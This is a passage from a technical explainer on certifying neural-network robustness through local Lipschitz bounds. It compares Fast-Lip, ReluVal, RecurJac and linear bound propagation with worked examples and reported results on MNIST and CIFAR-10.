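In the example, reaching the upper limit of 3 would require p + q = 2 (both neurons of layer 2 on), p = 0 (the first off) and p − q = 1 (only the first on) at the same time, which is impossible. Neighbouring entries of the partial product depend on the same neurons, but an interval records only the range of each entry. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes this dependency problem for interval bounds on a network's output.

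This loss can occur at every layer after the first multiplication. It does not occur in a two-layer network, because each entry of the Jacobian is a single sum in which each neuron appears once.

Taking the final norm loosens the bound further, because each entry's bound uses its own worst activation pattern. In the earlier two-input network with Jacobian row (p + q, p − q), the entry bounds for ℓ∞ changes are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, while the true maximum is 2. The example network does not show this loss because it has only one input.

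The final step adds no looseness when input changes are measured in the ℓ1 norm. The Lipschitz bound is then the largest absolute entry of the gradient over the region, and maximising over inputs first or entries first gives the same result. For the gradient (p + q, p − q), the ℓ1 bound is 2, which is exact if both neurons can be on for the same input.

Both losses come on top of the looseness from treating unstable neurons as independent.

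### The 2018 experiments

To test Fast-Lip, Weng and colleagues picked a random wrong class for each image and looked for the largest radius within which the method could certify that no change to the image produces that class. Fast-Lip calculates this radius by dividing the gap between the two class scores by its Lipschitz bound for that gap. The radius is valid only inside the region used for the bound, so the algorithm searches over region sizes in at most 15 steps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, gives the underlying guarantee.

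The networks were fully connected ReLU classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each figure below is an average over 100 random test images, excluding misclassified ones, with changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Larger radii are better. The last column gives the size of the smallest change an attack found, which is an upper limit on the true radius.

| Dataset | Layers × neurons | Operator norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
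|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | 0.00263 | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.1291 |
| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.1484 |
| MNIST | 4 × 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 1,024 | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.0218 |

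The operator-norm column uses the product bound. With three layers, the radius Fast-Lip certified was more than 150 times the product bound's and a little over half of Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lip and Fast-Lin both took about 1.1 seconds per image on one processor core.

Fast-Lip degrades with depth much faster than Fast-Lin. On MNIST, going from two to four layers cut its radius by a factor of 9.5, compared with 3.7 for Fast-Lin. The attack distances hardly changed, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lin's radius was about 17 times Fast-Lip's, although the dataset and input size also differ from those of the MNIST networks. Weng and colleagues explain that neurons in the last few layers of a deep network are likely to be unstable, which makes Fast-Lip too pessimistic.

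Zhang and colleagues judge that Fast-Lip gives non-trivial robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. The results in the table are roughly consistent with this. If pixel values span a range of 1, one step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the four-layer radius of 0.00264 is smaller than the smallest possible change to a stored image.

For very small networks, Weng and colleagues could compare Fast-Lip's certified radii with exact ones from Reluplex, a solver that checks the network's activation patterns case by case. With 20 neurons per layer, the exact radius was 2.9 times Fast-Lip's for two layers (0.078 against 0.027) and 4.8 times for three (0.068 against 0.014). On the three-layer network, Reluplex took an average of 11.6 hours per image and Fast-Lip about 5 milliseconds.

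#### Results in other norms

For ℓ1 changes, Fast-Lip certified larger radii than Fast-Lin on two-layer networks. With 1,024 neurons per layer, it certified a radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a linear-programming method that took 48 seconds per image to Fast-Lip's 1.4. Fast-Lip probably did better because neither of the two losses described above arises in a two-layer network under ℓ1 changes. The dependency problem appears with a third layer, where Fast-Lip certified 2.26 and Fast-Lin 2.60. With seven layers, Fast-Lip certified 0.09 and Fast-Lin 0.86.

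For Euclidean changes, the product bound was sometimes better than Fast-Lip in Weng and colleagues' own table, although they write that Fast-Lip outperforms it. On the four-layer MNIST network, the product bound certified 0.177 and Fast-Lip only 0.065. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the product bound certified 0.0108 and Fast-Lip 0.0033. In these networks, keeping sign information, as Euclidean norms do, apparently mattered more than knowing the region. Fast-Lip was better on the five- and seven-layer networks, so depth alone does not determine which bound is better.

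#### The effect of training

Training also changes how loose the bounds are. Weng and colleagues trained MNIST networks on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 0.3. On a four-layer network, this raised Fast-Lip's certified radius from 0.00145 to 0.050 and Fast-Lin's from 0.0082 to 0.112, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 98.6% to 98.1%. The larger radii reflect a more robust network. The gap between the methods also shrank from a factor of 5.7 to 2.2, which means that the network became easier for Fast-Lip to bound.

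### Earlier and parallel work

Bounding derivatives over a region to certify a classifier goes back at least to Hein and Andriushchenko's *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). They analyse networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function whose derivative is increasing, such as a smoothed ReLU. Over a Euclidean ball of radius R, the pre-activation of a hidden neuron with input weights u_r moves by at most R‖u_r‖ from its value at the centre. Because the derivative is increasing, its smallest and largest values over that range are at the two ends.

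They then directly bound the squared length of the gradient, which is a sum over pairs of hidden neurons. Each term is a fixed coefficient times the derivatives of the two neurons. The bound uses the upper limits of the derivatives where the coefficient is positive and the lower limits where it is negative. Hein and Andriushchenko found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than those from global Lipschitz constants.

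Neither this method nor Fast-Lip is always tighter, even with one hidden layer. Suppose the derivatives p and q both range from 0 to 1. If the gradient is (p + q, p − q), this method bounds each term of the squared length, 2p² + 2q², and gives a length of 2, which is exact. Fast-Lip bounds the entries by 2 and 1, which gives √5, or about 2.24. If there is instead a single input with derivative p − q, this method bounds each term of the square, p² + q² − 2pq, and gives √2, while Fast-Lip gives the exact value of 1.

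Hein and Andriushchenko write that their technique works for more layers in principle, but that the computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. Fast-Lip limits the computation by merging all paths into one interval per entry at each layer, but this merging causes the dependency problem.

The other early version is part of ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' 2018 verification system. It propagates intervals from the output to the input, which Fast-Lip can also do. It starts from the last weight matrix, multiplies by the interval [0, 0], [1, 1] or [0, 1] for each neuron, and then multiplies by the next weight matrix. It also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, because ordinary floating-point rounding could make a computed bound slightly too small. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues,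 2020) places both ReluVal and Fast-Lip in its category of methods that combine a search with layer-by-layer bounds.

ReluVal uses these intervals to decide which input's range to split first, not to compute a Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the bound on each input's derivative by the width of that input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. It also uses the intervals to find inputs whose derivative keeps the same sign over the whole region. The output is monotonic in each such input, so checking the two ends of that input's range is enough.

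The dependency problem can hide such a sign. On the region [0, 1], the example network's derivative is p, which lies between 0 and 1, so the network never decreases. ReluVal's forward pass correctly finds that only the first neuron of layer 2 is unstable. Its backward pass then computes p − p + p with a separate interval for each p and returns [−1, 2], which does not rule out a decrease. A pass that starts from the input does the cancellation first and returns [0, 1].

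## RecurJac: using known signs to keep layers correlated

Fast-Lip returns [−1, 2] for p − p + p because it gives each p its own interval before adding the terms. RecurJac, Zhang and colleagues' refinement of Fast-Lip, uses fewer intervals. If an entry of the partial product keeps the same sign throughout the region, that sign determines which value of the corresponding neuron's derivative is the worst case. The algorithm sets the derivative to that value and keeps the entry as an exact expression, so terms that share a p can still cancel.

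### The worst derivative for a known sign

Take a network with one output and multiply out the Jacobian from the output side. Let Yᵢ be the partial product WₙDₙ₋₁ ⋯ DᵢWᵢ, so that Yₙ is the last weight matrix and Y₁ is the whole Jacobian. Entry r of Yᵢ₊₁ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the output of neuron r in layer i. One more layer gives

Yᵢ[k] = Σ Yᵢ₊₁[r] · d_r · Wᵢ[r, k], summed over the neurons r of layer i.

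Here d_r is the neuron's activation derivative, which the pre-activation bounds restrict to the range [a_r, b_r]. This range is [0, 1] for an unstable ReLU neuron and a single number for a stable one. The previous step produced the bounds L_r ≤ Yᵢ₊₁[r] ≤ U_r.

Suppose L_r is at least zero, so Yᵢ₊₁[r] is never negative in the region. If the weight Wᵢ[r, k] is positive, increasing d_r never decreases the term, so the term is largest at d_r = b_r, whatever value Yᵢ₊₁[r] takes. If the weight is negative, the term is largest at d_r = a_r. These two choices swap when U_r is at most zero, and they swap again for the lower limit.

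Fast-Lip's formula uses the same derivative but also replaces Yᵢ₊₁[r] with L_r or U_r, which discards information about which later neurons the entry depends on. RecurJac skips that replacement for entries with a known sign. Once d_r is fixed at a number, the term is a constant times Yᵢ₊₁[r], so the algorithm can substitute the exact formula for Yᵢ₊₁[r] from the layer above.

### Merging two weight matrices

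Write d*_r for the chosen derivative. Since Yᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁, the terms with known signs add up to entry k of Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁Ŵ, where

Ŵ[m, k] = Σ Wᵢ₊₁[m, r] · d*_r · Wᵢ[r, k], summed over the neurons r with a known sign.

The matrix Ŵ connects layer i − 1 directly to layer i + 1. The product Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁Ŵ has the same form as Yᵢ₊₁, with Ŵ in place of Wᵢ₊₁, so it is the Jacobian of a network with one fewer layer.

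The lower limit needs a separate merged matrix, W̌, because the worst-case derivatives for it are at the opposite ends of their ranges. A network with several outputs needs a pair of merged matrices for each output, since an entry can be positive for one output and negative for another.

If L_r is negative and U_r is positive, the worst derivative depends on the unknown sign of Yᵢ₊₁[r]. RecurJac then uses an interval, as Fast-Lip does. The full upper limit on Yᵢ[k] is

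upper limit on (Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁Ŵ)[k] + Σ b_r · max(L_r · Wᵢ[r, k], U_r · Wᵢ[r, k]), summed over the neurons r with an unknown sign.

The larger of the two products is never negative, so the largest derivative b_r is always the worst case. The lower limit uses W̌ instead of Ŵ and min instead of max.

### The example network

On the region [−1, 1], the partial product from the output side of the example network is Y₂ = (p + q, p, p − q). Its entries lie in [0, 2], [0, 1] and [−1, 1], respectively. The activation derivatives of layer 1 are s, 1 and 1, and the weights are 1, −1 and 1.

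The first two entries are never negative, so RecurJac merges the first two neurons:

- For the upper limit, the first neuron has a positive weight, so s = 1. The two terms are p + q and −p, which add up to q. In matrix form, Ŵ is the column (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).
- For the lower limit, s = 0, which leaves only −p. The merged matrix W̌ is the column (−1, 0).

Since q is at most 1 and −p is at least −1, the two neurons together contribute between −1 and 1. The third entry, p − q, can have either sign, so the third neuron contributes its interval [−1, 1].

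| Method | First two neurons | Third neuron | Range of J | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 3] | 3 |
| RecurJac | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 2 |
| True range | | | [−1, 1] | 1 |

RecurJac does better on the first two neurons because it cancels the p before it applies any limit.

On the region [0, 1], all three entries of Y₂ equal p, which is never negative, so RecurJac merges all three neurons. The expression p − p + p simplifies to p, whose exact range is [0, 1]. This proves that the network never decreases on this region.

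### What the third neuron still costs

On [−1, 1], RecurJac's upper limit of 2 requires q = 1 for the merged neurons and p − q = 1 for the third. The second condition forces q to be 0, so no activation pattern satisfies both. The lower limit of −2 requires p = 1 and p − q = −1, which is also impossible. The dependency problem remains between the merged expression and every neuron whose sign is unknown.

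The loss is avoidable in this example because the third neuron is always on. Its derivative is exactly 1, so no worst-case value has to be chosen and the neuron could be merged whatever the sign of p − q. The merged upper expression would be q + p − q = p and the lower one −p + p − q = −q, which gives the exact range [−1, 1]. The published formulas sort neurons only by the sign of the entry, so they do not use this exception.

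An unstable neuron with an unknown sign is harder to bound, since no single derivative gives the worst case for both signs. Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their linear bound propagation method, in which interval bounds replace linear relaxations for these neurons.

Starting from the input avoids the problem in this network, because the partial product is then (s, s − 1) and both entries have known signs. In that order, RecurJac gives the exact result, [−1, 1], as does Fast-Lip.

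### The recursion

The example needs only one merge. In a deeper network, the merged problem still has several layers, so RecurJac applies the same step to it again. The following procedure bounds Yᵢ₊₁DᵢV, where V starts out as the weight matrix Wᵢ:

1. If i = n − 1, then Yᵢ₊₁ is the last weight matrix and every sign is known. Apply Fast-Lip's two-layer formula and stop.
2. Otherwise, use the stored limits on Yᵢ₊₁ to sort the neurons of layer i by whether their sign is known.
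3. Merge the neurons with known signs into Ŵ for the upper limit and W̌ for the lower limit, with V in place of Wᵢ.
4. Run the procedure on Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁Ŵ and keep only the upper limit. Run it on Yᵢ₊₂Dᵢ₊₁W̌ and keep only the lower limit.
5. Add the interval contributions of the neurons with unknown signs.

An outer loop runs this for Yₙ₋₁, then Yₙ₋₂, and so on down to Y₁, storing the limits each time. It works backward because sorting the neurons of layer i requires limits on Yᵢ₊₁.

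In a four-layer network, for example, the final pass starts with W₄D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. It sorts the neurons of layer 1 by the bounds on Y₂ and merges W₂ with W₁, which leaves W₄D₃W₃D₂Ŵ. It then sorts the neurons of layer 2 by the bounds on Y₃ and merges W₃ with Ŵ. The signs of the entries of Ŵ determine the worst derivatives in layer 2. These derivatives can differ from those chosen when bounding Y₂, because a different combination of paths passes through each neuron. The product that remains after the second merge has only two layers, so the sign formula gives its exact range if the remaining neurons can switch independently.

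For neurons with known signs, the merged bound is never looser than the interval bound. In a two-layer network, every sign is known from the start, and RecurJac gives the same result as Fast-Lip.

### Cost compared with Fast-Lip

Zhang and colleagues state that RecurJac takes at most n times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with n layers. Fast-Lip passes through each hidden layer once, which takes n − 1 steps. RecurJac needs one step to bound Yₙ₋₁, two for Yₙ₋₂, and so on, up to n − 1 for Y₁. The total is n(n − 1)/2 steps, which is n/2 times as many as Fast-Lip and so within the limit.

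This count assumes that the algorithm computes only the limits it uses. The call on Ŵ needs only an upper limit, so it makes only one further call. If every call computed both limits, the number of calls would double at each layer.

The number of steps understates the extra work on the Jacobian, because the steps also differ in size. With one output, a Fast-Lip step from the output side multiplies a single row by a matrix, while building Ŵ requires multiplying two matrices. The effect on total running time is smaller, because both methods first need pre-activation bounds, and computing those by linear bound propagation already involves many products of full matrices.

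### Summing entries before bounding them

Bounding each Jacobian entry separately and then adding up a row for the ℓ∞ norm gives a loose bound, because the entries' worst cases can occur at different inputs. RecurJac reduces this looseness by applying the sign argument again.

If entry J[k] is never negative, its absolute value is J[k]. If it is never positive, its absolute value is −J[k]. The sum of absolute values over all entries with known signs is therefore a plain sum of Jacobian entries with plus and minus signs. Because J = Y₂D₁W₁, this sum equals Y₂D₁ŵ, where

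ŵ = (sum of the columns of W₁ whose entries are never negative) − (sum of the columns whose entries are never positive).

The vector ŵ acts as a weight matrix with one column, so the algorithm runs its recursive procedure once more with ŵ in place of W₁ and keeps the upper bound. It then adds M_k for each entry with an unknown sign, where M_k is the larger absolute value of the entry's two bounds. If the network has several outputs, the algorithm repeats this for each row and takes the largest result.

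The example network has one input, so there is nothing to sum, but the function max(x₁, x₂) shows the benefit of the extra step. It can be written as σ(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, where an always-on neuron carries x₂. If p is the derivative of the ReLU at x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (p, 1 − p). Over a region where either input can be the larger, both entries range from 0 to 1, so bounding them separately gives a total of 2. Because both signs are known, the extra step can bound the sum p + (1 − p) directly, which gives exactly 1. This is the true ℓ∞ constant, since changing each input by at most ε changes the maximum by at most ε.

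The step doesn't improve the bound if the signs are unknown. For example, the bound stays at 3 for the gradient (p + q, p − q), whose second entry can have either sign.

### Other activation functions

Fast-Lip was designed for ReLU networks. RecurJac needs only an activation that is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere, and has a derivative between zero and some finite constant. The algorithm uses the activation only through the derivative range from a_r to b_r, which follows from the pre-activation bounds l and u:

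| Activation | l ≤ u ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ l ≤ u | l < 0 < u |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope α | α | 1 | α to 1 |
| Sigmoid, tanh, arctan | σ′(l) to σ′(u) | σ′(u) to σ′(l) | smaller of σ′(l) and σ′(u), up to σ′(0) |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. The last row applies to any S-shaped activation whose slope peaks at zero and falls off symmetrically. For example, a sigmoid neuron whose pre-activation lies between −1 and 2 has a derivative between 0.105 and 0.25.

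For these smooth activations, almost every derivative is uncertain, so a known sign is useful at almost every neuron. The merged matrix contains values such as 0.105 or 0.25 where a ReLU network would have 0 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their assumptions cover all common activation functions. GELU and SiLU, which many newer networks use, do not satisfy them, because both functions have a slightly negative slope for some inputs. The merging step would still work, since a term with a known sign reaches its extremes at the ends of the derivative range even if one end is negative. For a neuron with an unknown sign, the interval formula would have to compare all four products of the limits instead of two.

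### Max-pooling as ReLU layers

Like convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation (in a trained network) are linear, so they fit into the weight matrices. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch of an image, is not linear and acts on several values at once. To include it, Zhang and colleagues use the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂ and are needed only because every value has to pass through a ReLU. The identity is a small network whose first weight matrix has rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and whose output weights are (1, 1, −1). For a 2 × 2 patch, the algorithm applies this network to two pairs of values and then to the two results. A patch of m values needs a number of extra layers proportional to log m.

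The rewriting leaves the function unchanged but can loosen its bound. If x₂ can have either sign, both neurons that carry it are unstable. The derivative with respect to x₂ is t + t′ − p, where t and t′ are the derivatives of these two neurons. The sum t + t′ always equals 1, but the method treats t and t′ as independent, so it gets the range [−1, 2] instead of [0, 1]. The sign is then unknown, so the extra ℓ∞ step does not help, and the bound for the pooling operation is 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 1.

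Max-pooling often comes directly after a ReLU layer, whose outputs are never negative. Then σ(x₂) is always on, σ(−x₂) is always off and the bound is 1 again, provided that the computed lower bound on x₂ is at least zero. Linear relaxation alone can give a negative lower bound, because a lower line with a positive slope falls below zero for negative inputs to the preceding ReLU. Taking the tighter of the interval and linear bounds fixes this.

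### The 2018 comparisons

Zhang and colleagues plotted their curves of bound against radius for four networks:

- MNIST: 10 layers with 20 neurons each, leaky ReLU
- MNIST: 5 layers with 50 neurons each, tanh
- MNIST: 7 layers, narrowing from 1,024 to 32 neurons, ReLU
- CIFAR-10: 10 layers, narrowing from 2,048 to 128 neurons, ReLU

They extended Fast-Lip to leaky ReLU for the comparison and left it out for tanh. At small radii, RecurJac's bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. They tested only one image per dataset, which is little evidence of the typical improvement, but smaller bounds are consistent with the algebra, since merging never loosens a bound. Certified radii improved much less, by factors of about 1.15 to 1.74 on networks with three and four layers.

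The *RecurJac and CROWN* code repository includes commands for running this experiment. The Fast-Lip command changes only the Jacobian method, so the difference in results comes from the recursion. Both methods use pre-activation bounds from CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation that is tighter than Fast-Lin because it does not force the upper and lower bounding lines of a ReLU to have the same slope.

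The repository also includes RecurJac's output for one image of a handwritten 1 on the seven-layer network. At radius 0 the bound is 172, the norm of the gradient at the image, so the true constant is at least 172 at every radius. At radius 0.0127 the bound is 486, which is at most about 2.8 times the true constant. The bound rises to 2,157 at radius 0.0183. At radius 0.0264 the box is 1.4 times as wide as at 0.0183, and the bound is 171 times as large, at 368,216.

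This jump probably occurs because RecurJac relies on known signs. A wider box leaves more neurons unstable, which widens the limits on the entries of Yᵢ until some of those ranges include zero. RecurJac then uses intervals for the neurons behind those entries instead of merging them, which widens the limits in earlier layers and makes more signs unknown there. The bound levels off at about 2.03 million, compared with 19.35 million for the product of operator norms.

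#### Running times

For the CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues report these average times for one local Lipschitz bound on one processor core:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Non-recursive baseline | 2.4 seconds |
| RecurJac from the output | 10.5 seconds |
| RecurJac from the input | 1 hour |
| RecurJac from the input, starting after the first layer | 5 hours |

The paper prints the baseline's name as "FastLin", although the experiment compares RecurJac with Fast-Lip. The recursion took 4.4 times as long as the baseline, well under the limit of ten for a ten-layer network.

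Starting from the input took about 340 times as long as starting from the output. Starting from the input means bounding the transposed Jacobian, which treats the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image as outputs. Each value requires its own merged matrices because each has its own pattern of signs.

Zhang and colleagues expected that starting the calculation at the input would give tighter bounds, because pre-activation bounds get looser in later layers. The calculation then uses the tightest pre-activation bounds first, so its first partial products have narrower limits. The improvement was visible on the tanh network.

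The version that starts after the first layer is meant to save memory, because its intermediate matrices have one column per neuron in the first hidden layer instead of one per input. This reduces the number of columns from 784 to 20 on the MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, but only from 3,072 to 2,048 on the CIFAR-10 network. This version took five times as long, although smaller matrices should also take less time, and the paper does not explain why. For image classifiers, the paper recommends starting from the output.

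## Linear bound propagation through the derivative

When the sign of an entry in the partial product is unknown, RecurJac uses an interval for that entry and loses its dependence on later neurons. Shi and colleagues keep these entries as expressions too. They enclose each uncertain term between two sloped lines, as linear bound propagation does for the output of a ReLU, and pass the resulting linear function to the next layer.

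### The Jacobian as a second graph

A computation graph has a node for each operation in a calculation and an edge wherever one operation uses the result of another. The forward graph of a network computes the pre-activations z₁ to zₙ. Shi and colleagues attach a backward graph to it, which computes the Jacobian from the output side:

- Yₙ = Wₙ
- Yᵢ = Yᵢ₊₁ · Dᵢ · Wᵢ, for i from n − 1 down to 1
- the norm ‖Y₁‖

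RecurJac also bounds these partial products. The two graphs are connected through the diagonal matrices, because the entries of Dᵢ depend on the pre-activations zᵢ.

Writing the derivative as a graph makes it possible to use existing software that propagates linear bounds through general graphs. Shi and colleagues build on one such library, auto_LiRPA, which handles convolutions directly, whereas RecurJac's original program needs them written out as large matrices.

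The calculation has three stages:

1. Bound the pre-activations layer by layer, which gives a range for every activation derivative.
2. Bound the entries of Yₙ₋₁, then those of Yₙ₋₂, and so on down to Y₁.
3. Bound the norm of Y₁.

Every propagation in the last two stages starts at the quantity to be bounded and moves towards Yₙ. For a network with one output, the bound at each step has the form Yᵢ · A + c, where A is a column of coefficients and c is a constant. The last step reaches Yₙ, which is the known matrix Wₙ, so the bound becomes a number.

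Multiplying by a weight matrix is linear, so it needs no relaxation. Only multiplying by an uncertain derivative and taking absolute values in the norm need to be relaxed.

### Two lines for an uncertain derivative

Let y be an entry of Yᵢ₊₁ with limits L ≤ y ≤ U, and let d be the derivative of the corresponding neuron in layer i. If a ReLU neuron is stable, d is 0 or 1 and d · y is already linear in y. If the neuron is unstable, d can be anything from 0 to 1, so d · y lies somewhere between 0 and y. Whatever the sign of y, this means

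min(y, 0) ≤ d · y ≤ max(y, 0).

The right-hand side is the ReLU function applied to y. The left-hand side is the same function flipped horizontally and vertically.

When the sign of y is known, both sides are straight lines. For L ≥ 0 they are 0 and y, and for U ≤ 0 they are y and 0. When L < 0 < U, each side has a kink at zero, and Shi and colleagues replace it with the line joining its two ends:

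- upper line: d · y ≤ U · (y − L) / (U − L)
- lower line: d · y ≥ L · (U − y) / (U − L)

For example, if y lies between −1 and 1, then d · y lies between 0.5y − 0.5 and 0.5y + 0.5.

Other activations work the same way. If d ranges from a to b, with a at least zero, the upper line joins the points (L, aL) and (U, bU), and the lower line joins (L, bL) and (U, aU).

Shi and colleagues prove that these lines are optimal, meaning that any other line that is valid for every y in [L, U] and every d in [0, 1] is looser at every y strictly between L and U. For the upper line, this is because a valid line must be at least as high as the largest value of d · y at both L and U, and the chosen line equals that value at both. A different valid line must therefore be higher at one or both ends, which makes it higher everywhere in between.

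In the forward pass, any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for an unstable ReLU, and the best slope depends on the network, whereas the backward graph of a ReLU network has no slopes to tune.

The theorem covers one neuron at a time, with L and U given. The bound on the whole Jacobian may not be the best possible, because a relaxation that treated several neurons together could be tighter. The theorem also requires the lines to hold for every combination of y and d, although both depend on the same network input, so many combinations may never occur.

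Shi and colleagues note that a general relaxation for the product of two variables, taken from earlier work on transformers, would be about as loose as RecurJac's intervals. The standard upper planes for this product are U · d and y + L · d − L. Setting d to its worst value in the first plane gives the constant U. Averaging the two planes with weights that cancel d gives the sloped line.

### A line for the absolute value

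The norm needs only an upper bound on the absolute value of each entry. The absolute value is convex, so the line joining its values at L and U lies above it throughout the range:

|y| ≤ k · y + |L| − k · L, where k = (|U| − |L|) / (U − L).

For example, if y lies between −1 and 2, then |y| ≤ y/3 + 4/3. When the sign of y is known, the linear bound is exactly y or −y. This matches RecurJac, which in that case sums the entries before bounding them. When the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses a constant bound, the larger of |L| and |U|.

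Suppose a network has the gradient (q, 2p − q), where p and q are the derivatives of two unstable neurons and can take any values from 0 to 1. The second entry ranges from −1 to 2, so RecurJac bounds the norm by 1 + 2 = 3. Bounding |2p − q| by the line (2p − q)/3 + 4/3 instead gives the largest value of q + (2p − q)/3 + 4/3, which is 8/3. This bound is smaller because part of the q cancels. The true maximum of the norm is 2.

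The line helps only if the entry's range is asymmetric about zero. For an entry between −1 and 1, k is zero and the bound is the constant 1, the same as RecurJac's.

### The example network

On the region [−1, 1], Y₂ is (p + q, p, p − q) and the Jacobian is s · (p + q) − p + (p − q).

For the upper limit, s · (p + q) is at most p + q because p + q is never negative. The other two neurons are stable and need no relaxation. The coefficients of the three entries of Y₂ are therefore A = (1, −1, 1). Multiplying W₂ by this column gives (1, 0), so the expression simplifies to p, which is at most 1.

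For the lower bound, s · (p + q) is at least 0, so A = (0, −1, 1). Multiplying by W₂ gives (0, −1), or −q, which is at least −1.

The Jacobian lies in [−1, 1] and the Lipschitz bound is 1, which is the true value. RecurJac's bound is 2.

None of these steps used the sloped lines, because the only unstable neuron in layer 1 has an entry with a known sign. They are needed on the wider region [−3, 3], where all five neurons are unstable. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the derivatives in layer 1. The Jacobian is

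J = s₁ · (p + q) − s₂ · p + s₃ · (p − q).

The last entry lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is 0.5(p − q) + 0.5. The upper limit on J is then the largest value of (p + q) + 0.5(p − q) + 0.5 = 1.5p + 0.5q + 0.5, which is 2.5. The lower limit is the smallest value of −p + 0.5(p − q) − 0.5 = −0.5p − 0.5q − 0.5, which is −1.5.

| Region | RecurJac | Linear propagation | True range of J |
|---|---|---|---|
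| [−1, 1] | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| [−3, 3] | −2 to 3 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 2 |

On [−3, 3] the Lipschitz bounds are 3 for RecurJac and 2.5 for linear propagation, and the true constant is 2.

### RecurJac as the case with flat lines

For an unstable ReLU neuron whose entry y has an unknown sign, RecurJac uses an interval, which is a pair of lines with slope zero at the constants L and U. Shi and colleagues show that their method, with these lines and the same ranges for the activation derivatives, gives the same result as RecurJac.

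The correspondence also covers RecurJac's other steps. When the sign of y is known, the relaxed term is y times a fixed number, which is the worst-case derivative that RecurJac uses. Multiplying the coefficient column by the next weight matrix is the same operation as merging two weight matrices. RecurJac also uses flat lines for stable neurons with unknown signs, which loosens its bound by a factor of 2 in the example on [−1, 1].

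The flat lines are U − L apart at every y. The sloped lines are |L| apart at one end and U apart at the other, so the area between them is half as large. The benefit can be larger than this, because a sloped term, unlike a constant, can cancel against other terms in later steps.

If both methods start from the same derivative ranges, the sloped lines never give a looser final bound than the flat ones. This is because the sloped upper line is never above the flat one between L and U, and the later steps bound a combined expression at least as tightly as they bound its parts separately.

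### How the input drops out

The final expression contains only weights and constants. In a ReLU network, the region affects the backward graph only through the pre-activation bounds, which determine the set of unstable neurons. The derivative of each unstable neuron can then take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others, so the bound also covers activation patterns that no input produces.

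In the example network on [−1, 1], the four patterns that never occur also give a derivative of −1, 0 or 1, so including them does not loosen the bound.

The bound is loose for σ(x) − σ(−x), the pair of neurons that carries a value x in the ReLU form of max-pooling. Their derivatives, t and t′, add up to 1 at every nonzero x, but the bound on their sum is 2 over any region around zero, however small.

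Bounding t and t′ with linear functions of x does not keep the connection for ReLUs. Since t is 1 just above zero and t′ is 1 just below it, any valid upper line for either is at least 1 at zero. The two upper lines therefore add up to at least 2 there, whatever their slopes.

#### Linear bounds on smooth derivatives

The idea works better for smooth activations, whose derivatives change gradually with the pre-activation. Two 2025 papers use it to verify control systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) bounds the gradient of a neural Lyapunov function, a network whose output must fall over time to show that a controlled system is stable. It derives lines that bound the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid from above and below as functions of the pre-activation. Each line either touches the derivative's curve at one point or joins the curve's two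 ends, depending on how the curve bends over the pre-activation's range.

Suppose a tanh neuron has a pre-activation between 1 and 2. Its derivative falls from 0.42 to 0.07 over this range, so an interval bound on it is 0.35 wide. The derivative is convex here, so the upper line joins its endpoints and the lower line can be the tangent at 1.5. The two lines are at most 0.08 apart.

The narrower gap matters when neurons share inputs. If two such neurons have the same pre-activation and output weights 1 and −1, their contributions to the derivative cancel exactly. Interval bounds place the difference between −0.35 and 0.35, while linear bounds place it between −0.08 and 0.08, because the slopes cancel and only the gap between the lines remains.

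*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that define a safe set of states for a controlled system. The Jacobian of a single layer is its weights multiplied by its activation derivatives, so linear bounds on the derivatives give linear bounds on every entry of the Jacobian. The method then substitutes the bounds on each layer's pre-activations into the bounds on the next layer's pre-activations.

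Both factors in d · y now vary with the input, which adds a difficulty. Shi and colleagues avoid it by treating d as a free variable in a fixed range, for smooth activations as well as ReLUs.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses the input region without bounding Jacobian entries. It adds local information about the inputs to the large semidefinite program behind global methods such as LipSDP, and uses a compositional formulation to keep the computation manageable for deep networks.

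### Results as depth increases

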